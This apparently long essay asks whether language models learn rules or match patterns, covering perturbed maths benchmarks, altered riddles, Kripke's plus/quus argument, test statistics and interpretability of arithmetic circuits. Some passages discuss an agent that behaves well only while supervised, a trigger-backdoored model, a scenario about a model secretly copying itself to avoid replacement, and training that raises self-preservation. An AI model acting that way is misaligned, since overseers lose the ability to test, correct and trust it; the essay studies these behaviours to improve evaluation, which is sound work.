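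They also added facts that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. One small model lost over 65 percent of its accuracy on such problems, and even o1-preview's accuracy fell markedly. School problems rarely include a number the solver doesn't need, so a model that used every number would do well in training but get these problems wrong.

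The main result has not held up well. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the open models, taking into account that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. Scores changed significantly for only 8 models. The variants also tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had denied this. After adjusting for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant for 4 of those 8 models.

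This refutes the claim that all models of the time got worse, but it doesn't show that most were unaffected. With only 100 original questions, a small decline is hard to detect. Scores fell for 21 of the 25 models, which suggests a wider decline, but a few unusually easy original questions could have caused that, since every model answered the same ones. Długosz and colleagues did not retest the effect of adding irrelevant facts, so the kiwi result still holds for the models of 2024.

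Competition problems now give a harder test. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues, 2026) analysed a contest in which a model's correct answer counts as fragile if any one kind of rewriting lowers its accuracy by at least 25 percentage points. Among the olympiad problems, surface changes were decisive in 10 percent of cases or less. The most damaging alteration, decisive in 43 percent, was adding a premise that contradicted the rest of the problem. These shares are rough because they come from just seven problems, but they suggest that contradictory premises now reveal more than surface changes do.

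### When the wording stays and the problem changes

Ishraq and colleagues ran a larger test with 164 competition problems that contained a contradiction and so had no solution. Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a small reasoning model, never pointed out the contradiction in 274 attempts. In 44 percent of those attempts, it gave the answer to the original problem, as if the new premise were not there. Qwen3.5-4B used its whole token allowance in 79 percent of attempts without reaching a conclusion. An overseer would find a missing conclusion much easier to spot than an answer to the original problem.

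Larger models show something similar with riddles. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that a literal answer was enough, as with the cowboy who leaves on Monday. Nine models answered every item ten times. A hundred adults answered six items each, with pen and paper and no time limit. To see which riddles the models had memorized, the researchers also gave them the first 40 percent of each original riddle and asked them to complete it.

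| Solver | Genuine riddles correct | Altered riddles correct | Riddles completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | not tested |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |

People and models erred in opposite directions. Models had looked for a trick in 90.8 percent of their wrong answers to altered riddles. The best evidence of why comes from the memory test, where the more accurately a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. General difficulty can't easily explain both results. But Gemini 3.1 Pro recited as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved 86 percent of the altered ones, so a model can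 remember a trick and recognize that it doesn't apply.

The comparison with people is somewhat unfair to the models, because Fascendini and colleagues ran every model without its extended reasoning mode and asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation, while people could think for as long as they liked. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), six models counted letters correctly 80.3 percent of the time without reasoning and 99.3 percent with it. Reasoning may help less with riddles, since counting letters is clearly suited to working step by step.

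Some of the altered riddles are also odd questions. Asking what you call a fly with wings seems to set up a joke, and an item about spelling "that" without any T's still depends on wordplay. The scorers accepted unexpected answers if they were logically valid, which removes part of this problem. The study is good evidence that models answering immediately often respond to a question's surface form, but weak evidence about reasoning models that check a question's wording.

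Researchers testing grammar and meaning have drawn more sweeping conclusions from less evidence. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, tested o3-mini, a smaller relative of OpenAI's o3, at its high reasoning setting. The model accepted "More women have finished university than he has", which sounds fine but makes no coherent comparison. It correctly rejected 11 ungrammatical sentences but rejected 3 of 5 that the researchers counted as grammatical. They concluded that more computing power alone would not give such models a human-like grasp of how meanings combine.

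Several of the items can't support that. Sentences like the one about university are famous because they fool people too. The model also wrongly rejected "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize, and many English speakers would probably reject it. The invented word "glart" could have made a good altered test. The researchers had first asked about "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which is grammatical, but the version with "glart" also had an extra word at the end, so either change could have led the model to wrongly accept it.

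### "The Illusion of Thinking" and its critics

A later Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The models solved small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy collapsed to zero. Near that point they also began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their length limit. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped.

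Within days, Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that long solutions would not fit in the permitted output. A tower of *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 disks take 32,767. At roughly ten tokens a move, that is over 300,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. The objection is right about the largest towers, where failure was certain, but it doesn't explain the failures at around eight to ten disks. Ten disks take only 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens.

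Lawsen also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. Under the rules of the river-crossing puzzle, six or more pairs of people cannot cross in a boat that holds three, yet the researchers counted the models' failure to do so as an error. Lawsen is entirely right about this. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated the test with solvable versions, and models got over 100 pairs across. On the Tower of Hanoi, however, models still had trouble at around eight disks even when asked for only a few moves at a time, which is further evidence that the output limit was not the whole problem.

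A third objection was that models do much better when they are allowed to write a program. They readily produce a short function that solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks. That is a complete answer for someone who only needs the puzzle solved, but it is weaker evidence of generalization because textbooks have printed this function for decades. The failures show that a model can state a rule correctly and still not carry it out over hundreds of steps, much as people do when they lose their place.

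Later work supports that reading. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve a tower of 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They gave each move its own short context and let several attempts vote on it, which reduces the errors that otherwise build up over a long chain. So the original collapse was real, but it is better evidence about how models handle long unbroken chains than about whether they can reason.

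### People also reason better about familiar things

In a classic experiment, people see four cards reading A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must choose the cards that could break the rule "if there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Few people get it right. In 1982 the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students a version about beer drinkers and a minimum drinking age. Nearly three-quarters solved it, while none solved the version with letters and numbers, although the logic is the same.

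Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, found that language models, like humans, did better on this task and on syllogisms when the content fitted what they already believed or knew.

So worse performance on unfamiliar content can't by itself show that a solver has no general procedure, unless we are willing to say the same of Griggs and Cox's students. But this should do little to reassure an overseer. People have long experience of one another's mistakes and can often guess where a colleague will go wrong. The riddles suggest that models fail on different problems than people do, so a supervisor who expects a model to make the same mistakes as a capable human may check the wrong cases.

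### New mathematics from old ideas?

All these tests ask whether models fail on small departures from familiar problems. In 2026 models also succeeded on problems that nobody had solved. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He believed that the number could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder (2026) reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*

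By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had also disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from the 1930s, in three or more dimensions. The conjecture is that a map given by polynomials can be undone by another such map if a certain determinant, which measures local stretching, is a nonzero constant. Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify and that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems.

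These results refute the simplest pattern-matching account, in which a model can only return stored solutions or lightly edited copies, because there were no solutions to store. The results are still consistent with the idea that models recombine what they have learned. Mathematicians often make discoveries by combining known techniques in a new way, and a model might do the same through a long series of substitutions, each supported by examples in its training text. If so, recombination can achieve much more than the early critics supposed.

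This broader account seems hard to test. Chang and colleagues could calculate exactly which answers can be reached by substitution because they built their tasks from small tables, but nobody can do that for the mathematical literature. And if every possible proof counts as recombination, the account no longer predicts where a model will fail, which is why an overseer wanted it.

The new mathematics also measures something different from reliability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reports that the model had about 4,000 problems to work on, so it made progress on roughly 9 percent. For open problems that is extraordinary. But a search for a counterexample succeeds if one attempt in a thousand works and someone, or a proof-checking program, can recognize it. A model that approves expense claims has to be right almost every time, including on claims that nobody will check. Even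 the October collection contained an elementary kind of mistake. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*

Research without a clearly stated problem still seems harder for models. Epoch AI, which studies AI progress, gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

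This is what one would expect from systems that are good at recombining ideas but worse at judging which combination a task needs. It isn't proof, because human researchers also reuse ideas all the time and Epoch AI did not vary how familiar the tasks were. The contrast with mathematics may be due as much to how clearly the goal is defined as to the reasoning. With an open conjecture, the model knows exactly what would count as success. In a research task it has to work that out, as it does on a much smaller scale with an altered riddle.

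## Can any set of tests show that a model has learned the rule?

A model that fails an altered problem has shown a limit, at least under the test's conditions. A pass is harder to interpret, because any finite list of right answers fits more than one rule. The philosopher Saul Kripke's 1982 book, *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language*, centers on this difficulty, using an argument he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings.

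### Plus and quus

Imagine a woman who has done many sums, none of them with a number as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that she should have said 5, because by "plus" she has always meant a different function, which Kripke named quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Her earlier sums fit quus as well as plus. For example, 12 and 10 make 22 under both. Kripke agreed that the sceptic's suggestion is wild and surely false. But he argued that if it is false, some fact about the woman must make it false, and he looked for that fact without success. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* lists ten candidates he considered, including her past behaviour, her mental images and the instructions she may have had in mind. Checking the arithmetic doesn't help, because the sceptic accepts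 that 68 plus 57 is 125 and denies only that she meant plus.

This differs from ordinary doubt about induction, which concerns how to predict unseen cases. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example with functions that turn each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. A learner sees that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible outputs for 0. The obvious guess, *f*(*x*) = *x*, gives 0. But *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) also fits, and gives 9 if the arithmetic wraps around at 19. One of these functions is right, but the learner lacks the evidence to identify it. Kripke's sceptic, by contrast, grants the woman a perfect memory and access to every fact about her mind and behaviour, and maintains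 that this still leaves open which function she meant.

An overseer mostly faces the ordinary problem that nobody can test a model on every case. The overseer has decided that "+" means addition, so if the model answers 5 to 68 + 57, the overseer will mark it wrong, whatever the model "meant". The model will give some definite output for that sum, and anyone can find it by asking. Kripke's argument is still useful because the standard replies to it closely resemble the reasons people give for trusting a model on cases they haven't tested.

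### What the replies leave open

The most widely discussed reply is that the woman means plus because she is disposed to answer 125, even if nobody ever asks. Kripke objected that her dispositions are finite too. Meaning plus has what Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, calls "an infinitary character", but some numbers are too long for her to take in before she dies. A version of quus that differs from plus only for those numbers would fit everything she is disposed to say.

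Simon Blackburn answered that a glass can be disposed to break on Alpha Centauri even though it would decay on the way there. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Boghossian found the comparison unfair. The glass could have the same physical nature on Alpha Centauri, but the woman might need a brain the size of the universe, which would also let her beat Magnus Carlsen at chess.

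People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If her dispositions determine what she means by "+", she has made no mistake, because she has correctly computed a different function, addition without carrying.

An overseer can ignore the problem of very long numbers, since a model that fails only on inputs too long for anyone to enter will never cause trouble. The forgotten carry shows why the standard of correctness has to come from outside the model. But even an overseer who cares only about what the model is disposed to do has observed those dispositions only in the tested cases.

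Another reply is that plus is simpler than quus. David Lewis thought that quus is a less eligible meaning because its definition needs an extra clause. Kripke and Crispin Wright objected that people know what they mean without comparing hypotheses. This objection doesn't affect an overseer, who is comparing hypotheses about a machine. More seriously, as Ebtekar and colleagues discuss, simplicity depends on the language of description. In a language with a short word for quus, plus would need the extra clause. Training may also favour rules that people would not find simple, such as the shortcuts that Yang and colleagues analyse. Simplicity is therefore a good reason to dismiss an arbitrary break at 57, but a weaker reason to dismiss an exception that the training data make easy to learn.

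Suppose the woman's inner instruction for adding is to count out *x* marbles, count out *y* more, push the heaps together and count them all. The sceptic can reply that by "count" she meant "quount", which gives the usual result only for heaps like those she has counted before. The sceptic can reply in the same way to any further instruction. Kripke thought that a machine inside her would not settle what she meant either. Real machines are finite and break down, and deciding which outputs are breakdowns requires knowing what the machine is supposed to compute.

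An overseer needs less than Kripke demanded. If researchers knew that a model had a circuit for carrying digits and that nothing else overrode it, they could predict the model's sums without settling what it means by "+". This is the strongest of the replies for practical purposes, but it requires knowledge of the model's inner workings, which test answers don't provide.

Kripke's own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, was to stop looking for a fact that makes it true that someone means plus. Instead, a community may say that she means plus if her answers agree with its own often enough and her mistakes are not bizarre. This test helps people decide, for example, whether to trust a grocer to count apples. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, point out that it helps less with models. Other speakers keep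 correcting a person, but a benchmark compares a model's answers with a fixed set of past judgments. The community's practice also determines which answer is right, but doesn't show what ability produced it. Monitoring a model after release restores some of the ongoing correction, but the first bizarre mistake may cause harm before anyone can correct it.

### Safe, or safe under a condition

The same ambiguity arises for good conduct. Suppose a company trains an agent to make payments, and in all 10,000 training episodes a human supervisor is logged in. The agent learns never to pay without authorization. Two policies fit this record:

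- never pay without authorization
- never pay without authorization while a supervisor is logged in

Training can't reward one policy more than the other, because both lead to the same actions in every episode. Another 10,000 tests with a supervisor logged in would not distinguish them either. There is clearly a fact about what the agent would do at night with nobody logged in, even though the training record doesn't contain it. There may be no such fact about what the woman meant by "plus".

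Most such conditions are as far-fetched as quus, but some are not. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger appeared. The model became misaligned in other ways too, but only when the trigger was present. Anyone who tested it without the trigger would have found nothing wrong.

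Testers can rule out the supervisor condition by running tests with nobody logged in, and they can rule out any other condition that they think of and can vary. The hardest condition to vary is whether the situation looks like a test, because every test looks like one unless testers can make it indistinguishable from ordinary use.

### Longer sums and abstract formulas

Barman and colleagues apply Kripke's argument to benchmarks. A model's training data correspond to the woman's past sums, and a high score on held-out problems adds only another finite set of cases. They argue that the same holds for out-of-distribution problems, particularly as many supposedly new test sets may be close to the training data. They would rather test whether a model can form a general function and apply it repeatedly.

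In their first experiments, they trained each model on 50,000 sums and then tested it on longer numbers. In some versions they added a numerical signal to the input and gave the model extra training on features such as carries. In another they labelled each digit with its column. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

| Model and training | Longest numbers in training | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
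|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, plain text | 15 digits | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Lucie-7B, plain text | 30 digits | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| Lucie-7B, numerical signal | 30 digits | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, plain text | 20 digits | 76.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, numerical signal | 20 digits | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, column labels | 20 digits | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |

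Better internal information did not prevent the collapse in accuracy. After plain training, researchers could read the last digit of the sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal activity only 12.7 percent of the time, barely above chance. With the numerical signal, they could read it 84.8 percent of the time, but the model's accuracy still fell to 0.1 percent on numbers three or four digits longer than those in training.

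The main test of abstraction used 214 pairs of school problems and ten models with 135 million to 70 billion parameters. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model is told which letter stands for which quantity and has to produce the formula (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*. It then has to apply its own formula to the second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is 205 × 17 = $3,485.

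Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when they solved the second problem of each pair directly, with 91.6 and 90.2 percent correct. When they used their own formulas, they scored 86.9 and 72.0 percent. Barman and colleagues then increased the quantities so that the largest had 13 digits. Their formula scores fell to 43.5 and 30.4 percent, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3 to 2.3 percent, although it produced the right formula for over 85 percent of the original problems. Qwen3-32B found the right formula for 191 problems in both conditions, and got 181 of those right with the ordinary quantities and 90 with the large ones.

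Two further experiments gave models the rule. In 500 yes-or-no geometry problems, OLMo-2-32B gave the right answer 57.4 percent of the time, but only 17.6 percent of its responses had both a right answer and sound reasoning. In the other, models had to add two numbers by following a written procedure, one pair of digits at a time. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 percent for five-digit numbers to 39 percent for 35-digit numbers.

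### Does a collapse show that the rule is missing?

Barman and colleagues conclude that the models have not fully mastered abstraction or recursion, the repeated application of a procedure to its own results. The addition results refute any claim that these models learned to add numbers of every length. They also show that Lucie-7B's errors were not just random slips at a constant rate per column, because it would then have got about 98 percent of sums right with one or two extra digits, but it got only 13.6 percent.

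It is less clear what the model was missing without the column labels. The labels show which digits belong together but not how to carry, yet with them Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on slightly longer numbers rose from 0 to 72.9 percent. So the version without labels probably failed at least partly because it lost track of the columns. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that longer numbers test both the representation of the digits and the adding procedure. But they also count the labels' success as support for their view, because the labels add structure that examples alone don't provide. If failures and successes with extra help both count as support, these experiments are a weak test of the view.

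They are wrong to read a sudden collapse as a sign that a system has no rule. They expect a system that follows a rule to get worse gradually as it runs short of memory or precision, but a pocket calculator with an eight-digit display carries correctly up to its limit and fails completely beyond it.

A gradual decline in accuracy doesn't prove that a model has learned the rule either. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 to 39 percent as the numbers got longer. A constant error rate per digit would produce a similar decline, to about 48 percent at 35 digits. But the carries in the model's written working were right only about half the time, no better than guessing. For 55,900 + 40,560, it gave the correct answer, 96,460, even though its working came to 100,000.

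Most of the decline in the formula results probably came from the long arithmetic rather than from difficulty applying an abstraction. When Qwen3-32B solved the problems directly from the same labelled 13-digit quantities, it scored 45.3 percent, about the same as with its own formula. The Qwen models also ran with thinking mode disabled and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, so these scores are a poor guide to what they can do when they reason at length.

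Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, the knowledge or procedure a system has, from performance, what it produces under particular conditions. Someone who knows how to add may still forget to carry when tired. A model that has learned a rule can likewise fail because it runs out of tokens, misreads the format or refuses the task. Testers can check for this by relaxing the suspected limit, for instance by allowing more tokens, while keeping the rule the same. If accuracy recovers, the limit caused at least some of the failures.

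The distinction may not matter much to someone deciding whether to let a model approve expense claims, because a wrong approval costs the same either way. But it matters a great deal in tests for dangerous abilities, where failure is supposed to be reassuring. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites a study in which a simple scaffold (software that organizes a model's planning and connects it to tools) raised success on a number puzzle from about 7 to 74 percent. Failing a test without such help shows only that the model didn't succeed under those conditions.

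### What 300 passes establish

No finite test could establish that Lucie-7B can add. Barman and colleagues' test does support a narrower claim, that the model adds randomly chosen numbers of up to 30 digits with about 99 percent accuracy. A score is most useful when it comes with a range like this, because an overseer then knows when to stop relying on the model.

Within that range, the strength of the claim depends on the number of passes, as it did with the 2,000 expense approvals. Suppose a model passes 300 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 percent, the chance of such a record would be

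0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or just under 5 percent. Higher failure rates would make it less likely still. The tester can therefore say, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. Getting the limit down to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 passes, and one in a million takes about 3 million. A model that handles 10,000 claims a day with a 1 percent failure rate would make 100 mistakes a day, so 300 passes may be far too few.

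The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Three hundred rewordings of six claims are closer to six independent tests than to 300. The 50 versions of each question in *GSM-Symbolic* have a similar problem.

It also assumes that the tests come from the same source, in the same proportions, as the cases the model will handle. Suppose 5 percent of a company's claims are in foreign currencies and the test included none. The 300 passes then support a 1 percent limit on the failure rate only for the other claims. If the model got every foreign-currency claim wrong, its overall failure rate could be nearly 6 percent.

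Even a representative sample will usually miss a rare exception. If a model had a quus-like exception affecting one case in 10,000, a random set of 300 tests would have only a 3 percent chance of including an affected case. If the exception applied only when nobody was testing, no number of ordinary tests would find it.

### Which differences to test

Testers can use a random sample to estimate how often a model fails in familiar conditions, but to find out where its method stops working, they have to vary the cases deliberately. For expense claims, they could start with these changes.

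| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Combination | A contractor claims relocation costs, when only employees did so in earlier claims |
| Length | A claim has 60 receipts instead of the usual five |
| Content | The names, currencies or amounts are unusual, but the same rule applies |
| Wording | The claim arrives as a rambling email, or a familiar form contains one changed condition |
| Interaction | A hotel breakfast reduces the meal allowance, which affects whether the claim needs approval |

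Interactions between the parts of a problem are easy to overlook because each part may look familiar. In TranSGrid, the puzzle with boards of digits, models did much worse when moves interfered with one another. Wording should be tested both with new words and with small changes in meaning, because the altered riddles showed that a model can handle the first and still miss the second.

Changing one feature at a time is useful at first, because when a model fails on a claim that is long, strangely worded and full of interactions, testers can't tell which feature caused the failure. They still need to change features together, but the number of cases grows quickly. Five features with four settings each make 1,024 combinations, and 300 tests of each would take 307,200 cases. Testers can instead cover every pair of settings from different features at least once, which takes as few as 16 well-chosen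 combinations. That is enough to notice a pair that always causes failure, but not to estimate a failure rate.

Any of these tests can fail if its items have leaked into the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of new problems but has memorized the answers to 30 percent of a benchmark. It gets all the memorized items right and 60 percent of the rest, so it scores 30 + 0.6 × 70 = 72 percent, which is 12 points higher than it would score on new problems. Leakage can also reverse a comparison, because a weaker model that was trained on more of the test items may score higher than a stronger one.

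Keeping the exact questions secret is only a partial remedy. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, argue that a pretrained model may already have seen the supposedly new combinations in other text. They also object that correct answers don't reveal the rule used to produce them.

In one experiment, researchers showed models all 16 examples of a mapping from four-letter strings to small grids, holding none back, and asked for a program that would reproduce it. They measured how much each program had to list, on a scale where a compact rule scores 40 and a full table of the examples scores 320. When each letter controlled one row of the grid, programs by OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 47. When each letter controlled four scattered points, its programs averaged 318 and made almost no errors. In the second case, the model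 had essentially written out the table, but its programs would have earned nearly full marks on a test that checked only their outputs.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still useful because an overseer can inspect a program and run it on any input. But it does not establish that the model uses the same rule when it answers directly. On the Tower of Hanoi, models could write a correct program and still make errors when listing hundreds of moves themselves.

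### From test answers to safe conduct

Safety evaluations often try to measure what a model tends to do (its propensities) as well as what it can do, and many use questionnaires. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe one that casts the model as a babysitter and asks it to choose between exposing a child to something lethal and keeping the child safe. Almost any model can pick the right option, but that choice is weak evidence of what the model would do as an agent with access to email, files and a bank account.

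They argue that this inference requires a model's answers about described situations to carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that behaviour to stay much the same across real situations. They particularly doubt the first condition, because a model answering a questionnaire differs from an agent in four respects.

One difference between a questionnaire and an agent's task is the input. A model answering a questionnaire might read that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it can copy itself in secret, and then have to say whether it would. An agent in the same position would find the news of its replacement in one email among lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and lists of files, and nobody would point out the opportunity to copy itself. The agent also composes its own actions instead of choosing from a list. It sees the results and adapts over many steps, and its scaffold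 gives it memory and prompts it to plan.

These differences seem to matter in practice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite experiments in which models that usually refused harmful requests in conversation often carried them out as agents. In another experiment they cite, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence preliminary and leave open how large the gap usually is. Still, the evidence is strong enough that a good questionnaire score alone doesn't justify releasing an agent, though the score may still be informative about a chatbot.

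A safety result also applies to a particular version of a model. Hunter and colleagues trained or prompted three models, the largest with 120 billion parameters, to show more of one trait, such as cooperation or narcissism, and measured the effect on 23 others. The side effects were hard to predict. The best forecast of the effects of training on example answers scored 0.71, where 1 means a perfect ranking of the effects and 0 means no relation, and it required training other models on the same data. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 0.35 when it made forecasts from descriptions of the traits. The models' predictions about themselves scored 0.24.

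Some harmless-looking training had worrying effects in all three models. Training them to cooperate made them more willing to comply with harmful requests, by 0.84 standard deviations, and training them to claim sentience increased self-preservation by 1.10 standard deviations. Even training on examples chosen to teach no particular trait shifted behaviour somewhat. In Qwen3.5-9B, the side effects on average moved the model back towards how it was before its developers trained it to be an assistant, which suggests that further training can partly undo earlier safety work.

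Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used one language model to score the answers, although a second largely agreed with it. The size of any single effect is therefore uncertain, but their advice to repeat safety evaluations after any fine-tuning doesn't depend on the exact sizes. For example, a company that trains a tested model to be more cooperative with its staff can't assume that the old results still apply.

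Testers can also test the evaluation itself. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest using model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known fault. If an evaluation misses the fault, its clean results for other models mean little. For the payment agent, researchers could train a version that makes unauthorized payments only when no supervisor is logged in, and give it to testers who don't know the condition. If the testers found the condition, that would be good evidence that the evaluation can detect exceptions of that kind, but they might still miss an exception that nobody had thought to build.

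## Do the steps a model writes match the computation inside it?

If overseers knew which procedure a network used, they would not have to infer it from its test answers. Researchers have worked out the procedure almost completely for a few tiny networks and partly for some language models. They have also compared the computation inside language models with the steps the models write, and the two don't always match.

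### Addition as rotation

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the internal computation of a one-layer transformer that adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112, wrapping around at 113 as a clock does at 12. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right but most of the others wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 percent, another case of grokking.

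The network had learned to treat addition as rotation. It represents each number as an angle, and at one of its settings the number *a* becomes 14*a*/113 of a full turn. The number 100 becomes 12.389 turns, which is the same angle as 0.389 of a turn, and 50 ends at 0.195. These add up to 0.584 of a turn, the angle for 37.

The network stores these angles as sines and cosines, and combines them with a school identity:

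cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

It then scores every possible answer *c* by

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

where *k* is the setting, 14 in this example. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. A single setting separates the candidates poorly, since the wrong answer 45 scores 0.998. But the network adds up scores from five settings (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and 45 does badly on two of them. If all five counted equally, 37 would score 5 and 45 about 1.4.

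The evidence for this account is unusually strong because the account correctly predicts how altering the network changes its performance. Removing the five settings reduced performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it. A formula built from the five rotations alone reproduced 95 percent of the variation in the network's output scores.

This is rule-following as defined here, because the procedure works for pairs the network was not trained on and does not depend on which pairs it was trained on. The procedure is very different from what schoolchildren learn, and it covers only the numbers from 0 to 112.

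Nanda and colleagues also watched the procedure develop. The network first memorized its training pairs, then gradually built the rotation method alongside the memorized answers. Test accuracy rose sharply only after a constant pressure towards weaker connections had removed the memorized answers. For a while, the network contained a general method but still failed tests of it, so someone with only the test scores would have concluded that it had no such method.

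Another network trained on the same task may work differently. According to the literature review in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), later researchers found that changing the training settings could produce different mechanisms for the same sums.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues looked for an arithmetic algorithm in four general-purpose language models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and found none. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68 and required an immediate answer. To find which components mattered, they replaced one component's activity with its activity on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and measured how far the answer shifted. In Llama 3 8B, the components they identified accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance. About 200 neurons, or 1.5 percent of the neurons in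 each of the later layers, were enough to produce correct answers.

Many of these neurons respond to one simple property of the problem. One neuron activates when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to properties such as whether the first number is even. The combined effects of many neurons can pick out 158 even though no single neuron does. For example, if one group of neurons raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers ending in 8, and a third raises those of numbers below 165, only 158 is raised by all three.

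Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They could assign 91 percent of the most important neurons to a recognizable type. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the problems it applied to by an average of 29 points, from 95 percent, and lowered accuracy less on other problems. The model usually had relevant heuristics even for the problems it got wrong. Those problems had slightly more of them than the ones it solved, but their combined support for the right answer was weaker. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers saved copies during training, the heuristics accumulated gradually and explained most of the model's accuracy early on. The researchers found no sign of the late switch to a general method seen in the rotation network.

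This is good evidence of pattern-matching, although it may partly reflect how the models tokenize numbers. Llama 3 8B treats any number up to 1,000 as a single token, so its input doesn't separate the digits that a child would carry between. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a separate token for each digit might work differently. They also chose the types of heuristic by looking for patterns that people recognize, so they could easily have missed an unfamiliar method.

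### From Dallas to Austin

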